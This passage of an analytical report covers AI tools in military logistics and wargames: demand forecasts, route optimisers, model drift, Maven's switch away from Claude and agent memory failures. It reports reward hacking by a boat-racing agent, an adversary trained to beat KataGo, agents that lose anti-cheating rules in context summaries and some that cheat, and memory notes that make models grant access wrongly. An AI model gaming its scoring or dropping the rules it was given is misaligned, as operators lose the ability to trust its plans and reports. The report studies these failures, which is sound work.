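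Forecasting from the plan is better. Maven already holds the targets that staff are preparing to attack, so before firing begins, the proposed system could forecast a rise to 320 rounds a day. With the same safety margin, the reorder point would become 960 + 171 = 1,131 rounds. The battery would have to order at least three days before the attack. The forecast would still not account for an unexpected enemy attack.

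Plans can also be poor predictors of demand. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies most of the US military's consumable items, receives forecasts from the services based on their planned activities. *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026) reports that this input improves only 25% of the agency's own statistical forecasts. A sensible system would therefore show forecasts from past use and from plans side by side and prompt a planner to explain any large difference.

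Larger ammunition stocks are not always better, since they need more trucks and give the enemy bigger targets. Major Mikhail Jackson, an artillery officer, argues in *Black on Ammunition, Green on Forecasting* that a unit reporting "black", the status for critically low stock, may be doing what its mission requires. Low stock can be a sign of success if the guns have used their ammunition on the division's most important targets and a delivery is due. Planners can't distinguish this from a failing plan using an alert based on stock alone, so the display should also show the remaining targets and the next delivery.

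### Trucks, roads and losses

Assigning transport suits optimisation because the limits are mostly numerical. *A framework for optimizing sustainment logistics*, a study of resupply for an infantry brigade, describes an Army system in which a supply trailer carries either the equivalent of eight pallets or a 2,000-gallon water tank. The tank takes up the whole trailer, leaving no room for ammunition. An optimisation program can compare thousands of such trade-offs across a brigade, while a language model might propose a load that does not fit.

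Distance matters as much as the number of trucks. If crews work 12 hours a day, loading and unloading take two hours per trip, and the drive is an hour each way, each truck can make three trips a day. If a destroyed bridge doubles the driving time, each truck can make only two, and the fleet loses a third of its capacity without losing a truck. A change in the type of transport can have a similar effect. The Russian army relies on railways, but most of Europe uses a narrower gauge, so the army's supplies have to move to trucks at the border, as Rocky Mountain Navy's *#Wargame Wednesday* (2022) explains.

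Armies hold reserve stock for such problems. Unless the mission requires otherwise, brigades deploy with three days of supply and expect to receive another day's worth each day. This covers a missed delivery or two at normal rates of use. But if use rises by 60%, as in the artillery example, the brigade loses 0.6 of a day's supply every day even when all the trucks arrive, and its stock runs out after five days. A planner who looks only at the delivery record would see no problem until then.

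When the enemy destroys a convoy, the software has to remove both the trucks and their cargo before it runs the optimisation again with what is left. If it deletes only the trucks, it will still count the rounds as being on their way and won't reorder them. Crews who receive a new route every ten minutes may follow different versions of the plan, so staff can fix the next few hours' deliveries unless a road closes or a unit is about to run out. After each replan, a language model can explain what changed, using figures from the optimiser. A planner can check any predicted shortage with simple sums, as with the fuel warning at the staff college.

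### Efficient plans and predictable convoys

An optimiser that minimises average cost will tend to send everything by the cheapest road. Suppose the enemy has a 10% chance of closing each of two roads on a given day, independently of the other. If all the ammunition goes by one road, there is a 10% chance that none arrives. If half goes by each road, there is a 1% chance that none arrives and an 18% chance that only half does. The average delivery is 90% of the load in both cases. A battery that can fight for a day on half its ammunition is much safer with two roads, but a program that compares only the averages will rate the two plans equally and choose one road if it is even slightly cheaper.

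Planners can correct this by giving the optimiser a different goal or an extra limit, such as sending no more than 60% of a unit's ammunition by one road. They can also test the plan by closing roads in a simulation. The U.S. Army's *Flow Wars* describes a model that does this for sea, air and land routes. It calculates the best flow of supplies through a network under attack and identifies where the network is vulnerable.

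Extra stock held for safety usually looks like waste in peacetime. The U.S. Army's *Using Wargames to Understand Sustainment in LSCO* argues that logistics designed for efficiency in counterinsurgency may need to accept waste and higher costs in large-scale combat. A tool praised for cutting stocks may therefore be removing supplies that a force would need in war.

Efficient supply is easy for an enemy to predict. General Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command, called just-in-time delivery a "self-induced vulnerability" in September 2026. *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Reed wants AI to randomise routes and help "push" supplies forward, which means sending them before units ask. If three roads take two, three and four hours, a convoy that always uses the fastest is easy to ambush. If the convoy instead chooses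 at random, with equal chances, an ambush on any one road meets it a third of the time, but the average drive rises from two hours to three.

Random routes provide limited concealment, because an enemy who sees fuel and bridging equipment building up near a river can guess that a crossing is coming, whichever roads the trucks used. Access controls on the supply database don't prevent this, since the enemy is watching the trucks and depots. A force can build similar stocks at several places or send decoy convoys, but both use trucks that an efficient plan would assign elsewhere. Sending supplies before units request them also depends heavily on the forecast, since a bad one sends ammunition to the wrong unit before anyone there can object.

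Reed also warned that adversaries could manipulate the algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions". A false report that a road is mined could steer an optimiser towards the road where the enemy is waiting. Choosing routes partly at random limits how far the enemy can exploit this.

### A sustainment wargame played 1,000 times

Joseph Chretien, a retired US Army officer, tested some of these interactions with a computer version of his board game *Sinews of War*. The Army has used the board game in practical exercises in its sustainment courses, according to The Convergence's *Sinews of War*. *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (Chretien, September 2026) describes what happened when software played both sides.

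The game covers a theatre of war on a map of 24 by 33 hexagons. One fictional side, Natoa, has resilient supply lines and recovers its personnel well. The other, Marada, manoeuvres aggressively but has more fragile supply. Chretien translated the rules into Python using Google's Gemini, which wrote and debugged much of the code. The program chose actions for both sides and calculated movement, combat, supply use and replacements until each campaign ended. It ran 1,000 campaigns as a Monte Carlo simulation.

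Gemini wrote the code, but fixed rules in that code, rather than Gemini, decided each outcome, so Chretien could trace a strange result to the rule that caused it. When he found a faulty rule, he changed it and ran the campaigns again. The faults he found included "ghost trucks" and artificial stalemates. Some decisions that first looked irrational made sense once he saw the supply limits behind them.

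The first version measured supply routes as straight lines, ignoring mountains and other obstacles. Suppose a depot is 30 km south and 40 km west of a unit. The straight line is 50 km, but a road that runs east from the depot and then north is 70 km, or 40% longer. Supply would therefore have been too easy in every campaign wherever roads took a detour. As with any Monte Carlo simulation, running more campaigns would not have removed this kind of error.

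Chretien found that the way each side organised its supply mattered greatly. This is weak evidence about real wars because he had designed the game to make supply decisive, and he does not present the results as a prediction. He also judged which outcomes were implausible, so his repeated corrections may have pulled the model towards what he already believed. He considers the errors and corrections more valuable than the final win rates. The method is most useful for helping a headquarters find bad assumptions in a planning tool before it trusts the tool's plans.

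### Results from tools in use

The clearest measurements concern spare parts. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Reliability of Army Spare Parts Forecasts* (2023) found that the US Army's forecasts to the DLA were only 20% accurate on average in the 2021 financial year. The Army overstated its needs for some parts by $202 million and ordered $148 million of others that it had not forecast. The DLA reported the same accuracy for all the services together.

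The Army's software produced these forecasts from repair plans and parts lists, often years before the work took place, so the audit does not test modern AI. The Army had not kept the records needed to recreate its old forecasts, so the auditors could not find the root causes of the errors. A machine-learning tool would have the same problem unless it saved the data and model version behind each forecast.

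Overestimating demand leaves unused parts on shelves. In September 2023 the Navy's supply command was storing 2.5 million items, worth $2.1 billion, that nobody had ordered for at least five years, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026). Some parts are worth keeping in case a ship urgently needs them, but the auditors faulted how the command managed this stock.

The DLA reports that about 80% of its five million items average zero orders a year, so a statistical model has very little data to learn from. Bella reports that reusing past demand as the forecast was 50% accurate, three percentage points better than the agency's published forecast. The published forecast was also 15% too high on average. Reusing past demand takes almost no effort, so an agency should adopt an AI forecast only if it performs better.

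The DLA has tried three improvements.

| Project | Reported result | Basis for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Using the Army's internal consumption data for Bradley vehicle parts | Accuracy up 8% for fast-moving items, with no gain for almost 80% of items | Simulation. The agency changed its plan for the items that seemed to benefit in July 2025 |
| Combining several forecasting algorithms | Accuracy up 3.5% on average, and $102 million less over-forecasting across 50,000 items | Simulation from a 2019 project that the agency revived in 2025 |
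| Predicting suppliers' lead times with machine learning | Error down by 32 days | Estimate from a model of ten years of purchases. The agency changed 165,000 lead times in March 2025 |

The Bradley project addresses a weakness in the data. If Army units use ten of a part every week but the Army orders 130 every quarter, the DLA sees a surge four times a year. Weekly usage data lets it plan for steady demand. Only a small share of items benefited, which suggests that better data helps most with parts in frequent demand.

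The lead-time project is the strongest case because the agency acted on it. Lead time enters the reorder formula directly, so for an item used ten times a day, an error of 32 days means about 320 too many or too few parts on order. Managers did not accept every recommendation, and Bella describes many late-night phone calls about exceptions. The 32-day figure is an estimate, and the agency has yet to show how much the changes reduced shortages.

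The Defense Logistics Agency reports a quicker gain from another application, which tracks its material-handling equipment. It says that reports that took 45 days now take two or three minutes, and that better information helped it avoid about $10 million in purchases. Most of this benefit seems to come from having the records in one place, which requires no forecast.

Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and repair histories to replace parts before they fail. Over six years, the Army reported avoiding $24 million in costs on CH-47 helicopters and $215 million on UH-60s, according to Military Times' *US Army turns to predictive maintenance to cut mishaps* (2023). The Army also reported moving 6,237 maintenance hours on the CH-47 and 5,324 on the UH-60 to more urgent work. The savings are the Army's own estimates, because nobody can observe costs that didn't occur.

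GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), an evaluation by the US Congress's audit office, found that the services had promising examples but limited experience and few measures of results. Twenty years after the Pentagon's first policy on the subject, they still did not regularly replace parts based on the forecasts. GAO made eight recommendations on setting measures and monitoring results. By January 2026, the Navy had carried out its two, but the six for the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps remained open. The Army expects to develop its measures in 2027.

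The services keep adding tools. In August 2026, *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (Hlad, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps was testing a "logistics decision engine" for the region. *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported that the DLA had nearly 200 AI agents running autonomously in September. That number shows how quickly the agency is adopting agents, but it doesn't measure whether they order the right parts.

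Army doctrine now treats predictive logistics as essential, but the command system meant to support it was still in development with the 4th Infantry Division in 2026, according to Delaporte. There is even less public evidence from allied forces. Delaporte gives no figures on how well any AI tool forecast the units' needs in the French supply exercises.

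## Systems that are retrained or replaced during an exercise

In the artillery example, a forecast based on a 30-day average barely rose during the first three days of an attack. A system that learned faster would have ordered more ammunition sooner. The attack caused drift, a change over time in the data a system receives or in the system's own behaviour. Drift makes earlier test results less informative. Developers can respond to changed data by changing the model, but then the system's behaviour drifts too, and staff have to relearn when to trust it.

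### Why planners want faster updates

Conditions change during a long exercise. Red may switch from ambushing trucks to jamming radios, rain may close roads, and a brigade may move from open country into a town. If Blue's software keeps planning as it did on the first day, its plans may no longer suit the conditions, and Red can learn to predict them.

An AI strategy memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 made fast updates a policy goal (Department of War, 2026). The same memorandum ordered the data catalogues. Hegseth wants units to try AI tools in the field, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. He wrote that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as intended. He also ordered a funding review for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, which gives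 organisers a financial reason to include it.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend that other headquarters copy the XVIII Airborne Corps, where operators and software engineers develop tools together. They also recommend using new tools during real operations so that the engineers get feedback. Engineers can often act on that feedback by fixing a display or adding a missing rule, without changing the model.

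### Three ways to change a model

Developers can keep training a model on data from the exercise. Suppose a forecasting model predicts that a battery will fire 210 rounds and the battery fires 320. A training program calculates the error and adjusts the model's weights so that the same inputs would produce a higher forecast. The program can update a small forecasting model this way after every report. For a language model, developers would more likely collect several hundred corrected answers and train on them overnight.

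Retraining requires correct answers in a consistent format. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper on how the US services buy AI, gives the example of a Navy model trained on sonar data. The Army could not use the model without training it on Army data. If the two services label or store their data differently, the retraining cannot start. A joint exercise would face the same problem with fuel and ammunition records.

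Developers can also train the software with reinforcement learning on simulated results. Overnight, it might write 16 resupply plans for the next day, run each through a simulator 100 times and adjust its weights to make plans like the best ones more likely. It can repeat this for thousands of problems, which gives it far more practice than any exercise could, although all of that practice is in the simulator.

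Finally, a supplier or an armed force can replace the model with a newer version or a competitor's product. Replacement may change every weight at once, including those used for tasks the old model did well. The new model may also have learned nothing from the exercise.

| Change | When it could happen | Public evidence of military use |
|---|---|---|
| Training on incoming data | After each report, or overnight | Proposed. Pentagon officials discussed training models on classified data in March 2026, but in a secure data centre and not as part of a running exercise |
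| Reinforcement learning from simulated results | Between turns, or overnight | Inferred. The January memorandum orders "feedback loops" between simulation, development and operations without stating that they would change weights |
| Replacement | Whenever a new model has approval | Documented. The Pentagon replaced the language model in Maven in 2026 |

The feedback loops in Ender's Foundry, the simulation project in the memorandum, could involve automatic retraining or just analysts who read simulation results and change the software by hand. Public accounts of military exercises do not describe models that retrain while running, so the experimental evidence on how such models fail comes from outside the military.

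### The cost of learning quickly

A simple forecasting rule shows the trade-off between learning quickly and learning reliably:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × new observation

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how far each observation moves the estimate. After a sudden change, each observation multiplies the remaining error by (1 − a), so after five observations (1 − a)⁵ of the original error remains. Random variation in the observations also makes the estimate fluctuate. If that variation is independent from day to day, the standard deviation of these fluctuations settles at √(a / (2 − a)) times that of a single observation.

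| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error left after five observations | 59% | 3% |
| Noise in the estimate, compared with one observation | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Effect of one report that is 1,800 rounds too high | +180 rounds | +900 rounds |

For the battery whose use jumped from 200 to 320 rounds a day, the slow forecast reaches 249 after five days and the fast one 316, ignoring noise, so the fast one is better during the attack. On ordinary days the slow one is better because it fluctuates less. Daily use has a standard deviation of 60 rounds, which makes the slow forecast fluctuate by about 14 rounds and the fast one by about 35. With a three-day wait for deliveries, the reorder point fluctuates by about 41 rounds with the slow forecast and 104 with the fast one, compared with a safety margin of 171.

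A clerk who types 2,000 instead of 200 could produce the last row of the table. The slow forecast would rise from 200 to 380 and the fast one to 1,100. Because a single report moves the fast forecast five times as far as the slow one, Red could exploit the fast forecast by planting a false report. Developers of a neural network face a similar choice when they decide how far each training step should move the weights, although the network does not follow this one-line formula.

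Developers can avoid some of this trade-off by having the system learn slowly until a separate test detects a sudden change, then learn quickly for a while. In the artillery case, a day of 320 rounds or more had about a 2.3% chance under the old conditions. If days were independent, three in a row would happen by chance about once in 85,000 tries, and an alarm on the third day would be well justified. But heavy days tend to come together, so such a run is more likely than that.

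Detecting a change in conditions also takes time, and *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 100 studies, lists this delay as one of the main measures of an adaptive system. The survey concludes that some adaptive methods consistently beat fixed models when conditions change, although the field lacks standard tests across different subjects. It also lists self-correction without continuous human oversight as an advantage of such systems. A headquarters may see this as a drawback, because officers would be using a model that had changed without their knowledge.

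### Forgetting earlier conditions

When a model trains on new data, it can lose what it learned from older data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A planning model that trains for a week on supplying a town under siege may get worse at supplying a fast advance.

Whether the old knowledge is worth keeping depends on what has changed. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between "virtual" drift, in which new situations appear but the old answers remain right, and "real" drift, in which the same situation now needs a different answer. If Blue moves from desert to forest, its knowledge of desert fuel use is still correct and could be useful later. If Red used to shell the bridge before a feint and now shells it before a real attack, the old lesson is harmful.

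One type of virtual drift closely fits the artillery case. A model may have seen a few days of heavy fighting among hundreds of quiet ones and learned only a rough rule for them. When heavy fighting becomes normal, the model relies on that rule every day. Cossu and colleagues tested methods designed to adapt quickly and methods designed to retain knowledge, and found that each kind struggled to do both.

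In some conditions, retaining what a system has already learned helps more than adapting faster. In *LiLib*, Tran (2026) simulated a radio-relay drone whose software predicts how much strength a signal will lose on its way to the ground, which depends heavily on the buildings below. The drone flew over suburban, urban, dense urban and high-rise areas three times each, taking 300 measurements per visit, and the software was never told which area it was over.

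Tran's method, LiLib, keeps a small library of models. When the average error over the last 20 measurements gets too large, the software tries all the stored models on the next 20. It reuses the best model if it is accurate enough and otherwise starts a new one. Tran compared this with simpler methods over ten simulated missions.

| Method | Average error (decibels) | Error just after returning to a known area |
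|---|---|---|
| Train on the first area, then freeze the model | 16.80 | 16.76 |
| Train one model on all past data | 10.45 | 11.04 |
| Train only on the last 100 measurements | 5.89 | 12.29 |
| Keep a library of models (LiLib) | 4.03 | 5.70 |
| Reference method that is told the area | 3.24 | 3.13 |

The model trained on the last 100 measurements was the best of the simpler methods overall. Just after the drone returned to an area, however, it did worse than the model that averaged all measurements, because it had discarded the earlier data from that area. LiLib more than halved the 100-measurement model's error just after a return. It helped much less in areas the drone had never visited, where the error just after arrival was 10.02 decibels with LiLib and 11.45 with the 100-measurement model.

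The drone's communications also improved less than the predictions did. LiLib cut the average prediction error by about 32% compared with the 100-measurement model, but the drone could send only 4% more data. Failed transmissions fell from 21.1% to 17.9%. The same could happen with a supply forecast if most of the improvement came on days when the battery had plenty of ammunition anyway.

Tran generated the radio data with the same family of equations that inspired the models' inputs, which probably makes every learning method look better than it would on real data. The areas also changed abruptly, whereas a real suburb blends into a city. When Tran added more noise, LiLib often merged the urban and dense urban areas into a single model. Each model had only five weights, so storing four was easy. Keeping four versions of a large language model and choosing among them during an exercise would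 be much harder.

The result is still a useful guide for exercises in which conditions repeat, such as a cycle of attack, defence and attack again. Developers could save a copy of the forecasting model at the end of each phase and test the saved copies on new reports before retraining. The test matters because Red may have changed its tactics since a copy was saved, and that copy would then make wrong forecasts with high confidence.

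### Learning the exercise too well

Blue's software often faces the same Red team throughout an exercise. If that team always attacks after dark, the software learns to send convoys by day, and its results improve. Some of that improvement comes from learning how a few officers like to fight, and it may not carry over to another Red team or a real enemy, who could attack during the day.

If a Blue planner has met only one Red team, a rising win rate during an exercise is weak evidence that its plans are improving in general. The Go program KataGo had seen far more variety than such a planner, having learned mostly by playing against itself, and it became stronger than the best humans. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues then trained an opponent specifically to beat it, and in work published in 2023 that opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. The opponent was not good at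 Go, but it led KataGo into situations that self-play had not taught it to handle, and human experts could copy the method. Exercise organisers could rotate Red teams and keep one for testing that the software never trains against.

Software trained by reinforcement learning can also exploit errors in the simulator or in the scoring, whichever side it plays. In 2016 OpenAI described software it had trained on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The software steered its boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the software scored about 20% more than human players.

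Chretien corrected faults such as the "ghost trucks" when he found them in his sustainment game. Reinforcement learning would instead make a system more likely to produce plans that exploit such a fault, because those plans win. Testing the best-performing plans in a different simulator would expose some of the plans that rely on a fault, as long as the two simulators don't share that fault.

Some false lessons come from the exercise rules. Safety officers may forbid driving without lights, umpires may return "dead" crews the next morning, and everyone knows which day the exercise ends, so units lose nothing by firing their last shells on the final afternoon. A model trained on records of such exercises could learn to run stocks down to zero in the second week of any campaign. In Payne's nuclear games, GPT-5.2 escalated much more when it had a deadline, which suggests that a model may act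 differently because a game has a set end, even without training on exercise records.

When the frozen model in Tran's experiment was used outside the setting it was trained in, its average error was about five times that of the reference method. This is only a rough guide for a supply-planning system moved from an exercise to a war, for which the ratio could be much smaller or larger. Developers can reduce the error by marking data that exercise rules have distorted and leaving it out of training.

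### Learning from the system's own advice

A planning system influences the events it later learns from. Suppose Red is equally active at two river crossings, and the system sends nine patrols to the northern one and one to the southern. Each patrol has a 30% chance of seeing Red. On average, they report 2.7 sightings in the north and 0.3 in the south, so the north looks nine times as active. If the system assigns the next day's patrols in proportion to sightings, the imbalance continues. If it sends them all to the crossing with more sightings, it stops learning about the south.

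Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed this effect in a 2018 study of predictive policing, which uses past records to decide where to send officers. In their model, officers recorded the crime they found where the software had sent them, and those records then trained the software. Nearly all the officers could end up in one district even when the true crime rates were similar. In the patrol example, dividing sightings by the number of patrols removes the error, giving 0.3 sightings per patrol at both crossings. That correction is impossible for a crossing that received no patrols, so the software should keep sending a few patrols to crossings chosen at random.

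Good advice can also produce misleading data. If the system warns of an ambush on the eastern road and the convoy takes another route, no ambush is recorded. A model trained on that record would learn that the road was safe and the warning was a false alarm. Staff can prevent this by recording each piece of advice, whether anyone followed it, and what happened. Random tests of the system's warnings are less attractive, because a commander might risk a small drone on a road rated as dangerous but would not risk a fuel convoy.

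### What happened when Maven changed models

Replacement is the only kind of change that the US military has tried on a large scale. In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which started a six-month phase-out of its Claude models, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Maven was one of the systems that used Claude. The contract dispute over permitted uses led to the designation, so the timing was unrelated to the model's performance or to any exercise schedule.

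Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that installing another model is simple and can take minutes. Adapting everything built around the model takes more work. Maven contained prompts and workflows developers had created with Anthropic's coding tool, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon expected to lose agents they had built to search large collections of data. Some staff went back to doing those searches by hand in Excel.

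One contractor told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement on military networks could take 12 to 18 months. But Maven switched in under six months. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir carried out the work and has an interest in saying it went well. It is plausible that operations continued, but that does not show whether the new models make more or fewer mistakes on the same tasks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. In March,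 an IT contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These are impressions, possibly of different versions, and a headquarters choosing a model for planning would need to measure both speed and consistency.

Users also have to relearn where to look for errors. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at CSET and a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. In the early stages, she expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

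Replacing a model with a more accurate one during an exercise can make a staff's results worse for a time. Suppose the old model makes ten errors in every 100 answers. Eight are of a kind that the staff know about and catch, so they miss two. The new model makes six errors in every 100 answers, but only one is of the familiar kind, so they miss five. The officers who knew the old model best would probably have to change the most habits.

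The way Claude was used limited the disruption. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software, present only in certain places and unable to fire a weapon. Replacing such a model leaves the stock database and the route optimiser unchanged. Replacing the model in an agent that chooses its own sources and tools would affect many more steps of a plan.

Replacements can also be reversed. Some officials delayed the move or prepared to return to Claude because they expected a settlement. In August a federal district judge ruled against the Pentagon's actions (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), but in September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). If the appeals court had ruled against the Pentagon, some staffs might have had to adjust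 to two changes of model within a year. Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never again depend on a single model.

### The 30-day target

In the January memorandum, Hegseth directed the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to set up a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Courtney calls it a mandate, which is fair for the office that has to arrange it. But the text requires only the ability to deploy within 30 days and does not order every unit to switch by then.

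Current approval procedures are much slower. Courtney writes that all three services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive rules not set by law, but it deals with delays case by case after they arise. The Pentagon announced in December 2025 that ChatGPT and Grok would come to GenAI.mil, and both arrived on 31 August 2026. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before ChatGPT's approval. Adding a new supplier should take longer than updating a model from an approved supplier, so this delay does not prove that 30 days is unrealistic for updates.

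If the Pentagon meets the target, planners will have to expect the model to change during longer exercises. With a new model every two months, a six-month cycle of planning, rehearsal and play would use three models. Differences between the first wargame and the last would then reflect changes in the software as well as in the plan.

Uneven approval could also leave units using different versions of a model. An authorisation for the Army's main network does not automatically cover devices in the field, which need a separate assessment. A division headquarters might have this month's model while its brigades still use an older one, and the two could give different answers about the same convoy. Organisers can avoid this by keeping everybody on one version until the exercise ends, unless a serious fault forces a change. Staff would miss a few weeks of improvements, but they would know which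 model had produced the results.

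## Systems that change through memory and context

Keeping everyone on one version of a model fixes its weights. An agent built on that model can still plan differently on day three of an exercise than on day one, because the contents of its context window change throughout the exercise.

| What has changed | Example by day three | Effect on the agent's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The window holds 30 earlier plans and the staff's corrections | New plans repeat the assumptions of old ones |
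| Saved notes | The agent has noted that one transport company is often late | That company gets shorter routes |
| Retrieved records | Engineers have filed a lower weight limit for the floating bridge | Heavy convoys cross in smaller groups |
| Tools | Staff have connected a ferry timetable | Ferries appear in plans for the first time |
| Subgoals | The agent has added "protect the bridge" to its tasks for supplying the battalion | Escorts move from the convoys to the bridge |

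Most of these changes are useful. An agent that ignored the bridge's new weight limit could send an overweight truck across it. Memory that carries over between shifts gives officers coming on duty the current picture they want, but it also preserves mistakes.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes records of particular events from general knowledge drawn from them. For example, an agent might record that "Convoy 3 waited 40 minutes at the bridge on Tuesday" and conclude that "Convoys are slow at the bridge". The general statement leaves out the date, the length of the wait and the possibility that a flat tyre caused it.

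### One note, two shifts

At 22:00 on the second night of the Arden exercise, an agent planning Blue's fuel routes concludes that a Red artillery battery covers the eastern road. This conclusion depends on three inferences: that an intercepted radio signal came from an artillery battery and not a supply unit, that the battery is still near where it transmitted, and that its guns can reach the road. If each inference is 70% likely to be right and they are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Before the night shift leaves, the agent saves a note that reads "Red battery covers eastern road".

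At 06:00 the day shift asks for supply routes. The agent retrieves the note, treats it as an observation and sends 12 trucks by the northern road, which adds an hour each way. In its plan, it gives "known Red artillery" as the reason. The officer on duty sees a clear reason for the detour and approves it. The agent then records in a new note that the eastern road is closed, leaving out the battery.

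A commander who knew that the road had a 34% chance of being shelled could send a drone to look, but the note makes that seem unnecessary. A careful commander might avoid the road in either case.

Richard and colleagues describe a similar failure in an invented scenario, in which an agent maintains a naval task group's picture across watches and hands over its own inferences mixed with observations. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, shows how this can happen in experiments on two commercial memory products that turn conversations into stored facts. In a test with a planted, tentative remark that a user, Alice, had become an administrator, both products always stored the remark as a confident statement. A simpler system that stored the original words kept the tentative phrasing.

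Kwon then asked five models to decide on access requests when Alice was not an administrator. When a note stated flatly that she was, all five wrongly granted 81% of requests. When it said she was "probably" an administrator, the rate fell to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model. Attributing the flat statement to a user usually made no difference. The models therefore responded mainly to how confident the note sounded, and the day shift's agent would get that confidence wrong. These were small, artificial tests on older models, so the percentages don't show how often a military system would fail.

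### Notes that were once true

A note that is accurate when the agent writes it can also become wrong later. In one of Kwon's tests, Alice had been an administrator but lost the role in a conversation that never reached the memory software. The agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other. When the stored conversation included the correction, the agent granted none.

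An agent may store a correction but fail to connect it to the earlier note it affects. Suppose the agent records on day one that the eastern route, which depends on a floating bridge, is passable. On day two, an engineer reports damage to the bridge without mentioning the route. A search for "eastern route" on day three may find only the day-one note.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested this with agents that publish items such as software packages, each of which is safe only if everything it depends on is safe. An agent with ordinary notes published 62% of the items that had become unsafe because of a failure elsewhere in the dependency chain. When each note also listed what it depended on, and software withdrew the approval if any of those things failed, the share fell to 0.3%. An agent that could see all the notes at once still published 25%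 of the unsafe items, although it had the information and often just did not connect it.

Agents can also damage good notes by rewriting them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without notes. They had the model rewrite its general lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. It still solved all of them when it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, so the repeated rewriting caused the damage.

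Newer models have the same problem, though the size of the loss varies. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let agents manage their own notes over 400 steps and measured how many puzzles they solved.

| Model | No notes | Best result with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

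All four models benefited from notes at first, so a short trial would have made the notes look like a clear improvement. By the end, only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better than it had without notes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early lessons anchor later ones because each rewrite starts from the previous version. In other tests, keeping the original records worked about as well as writing lessons, or better. A headquarters could therefore keep the original convoy reports and have the agent write general lessons from them only occasionally.

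### Instructions lost when the window fills

A long conversation causes problems even before it fills the context window. *Slipstream* (2026) cites research in which accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as the text grew longer, even though all the relevant information was still there. Many agents therefore summarise their work well before the window is full, delete the old conversation and continue from the summary. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes such a summary as a prediction of what the agent will need later.

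These predictions favour the task over the rules for doing it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a program to rebuild and three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth dropped about two, even though the agents had been told to keep constraints in their summaries. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

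Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work or what to leave alone. In the Arden exercise, a summary would probably keep "deliver 90,000 litres by dawn" but would be much more likely to lose "keep the main road clear for casualties".

An agent that loses a rule does not always break it. In the rebuilding task, agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so losing the rules could not have caused the cheating. Test scores may not show that a rule has been lost. For the two models with the largest context windows that summarised often enough to judge, the number of summaries made little difference to their scores. Similarly, a plan that blocked the ambulances could score full marks in a wargame that measured only fuel deliveries.

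Officers at the US Army's staff college also had to re-enter background material during their wargame because the agent's context window was full. Five rulings of 1,200 words each would take up only about 8,000 of the window's 128,000 tokens, so the scenario, doctrine and other material probably filled most of it. Giving the agent more reference material therefore leaves less room for the game.

Small Wars Journal also mentions "context drift" in earlier versions of the college's set-up, but doesn't define the term or say which of the later aids, such as the structured spreadsheet, helped most. The bias towards Blue may have come from the model's training or the wording of the prompts rather than from a long conversation. The account is evidence that military users encounter these problems, but it does not show how common they are or what causes them.

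### Old choices and shifting goals

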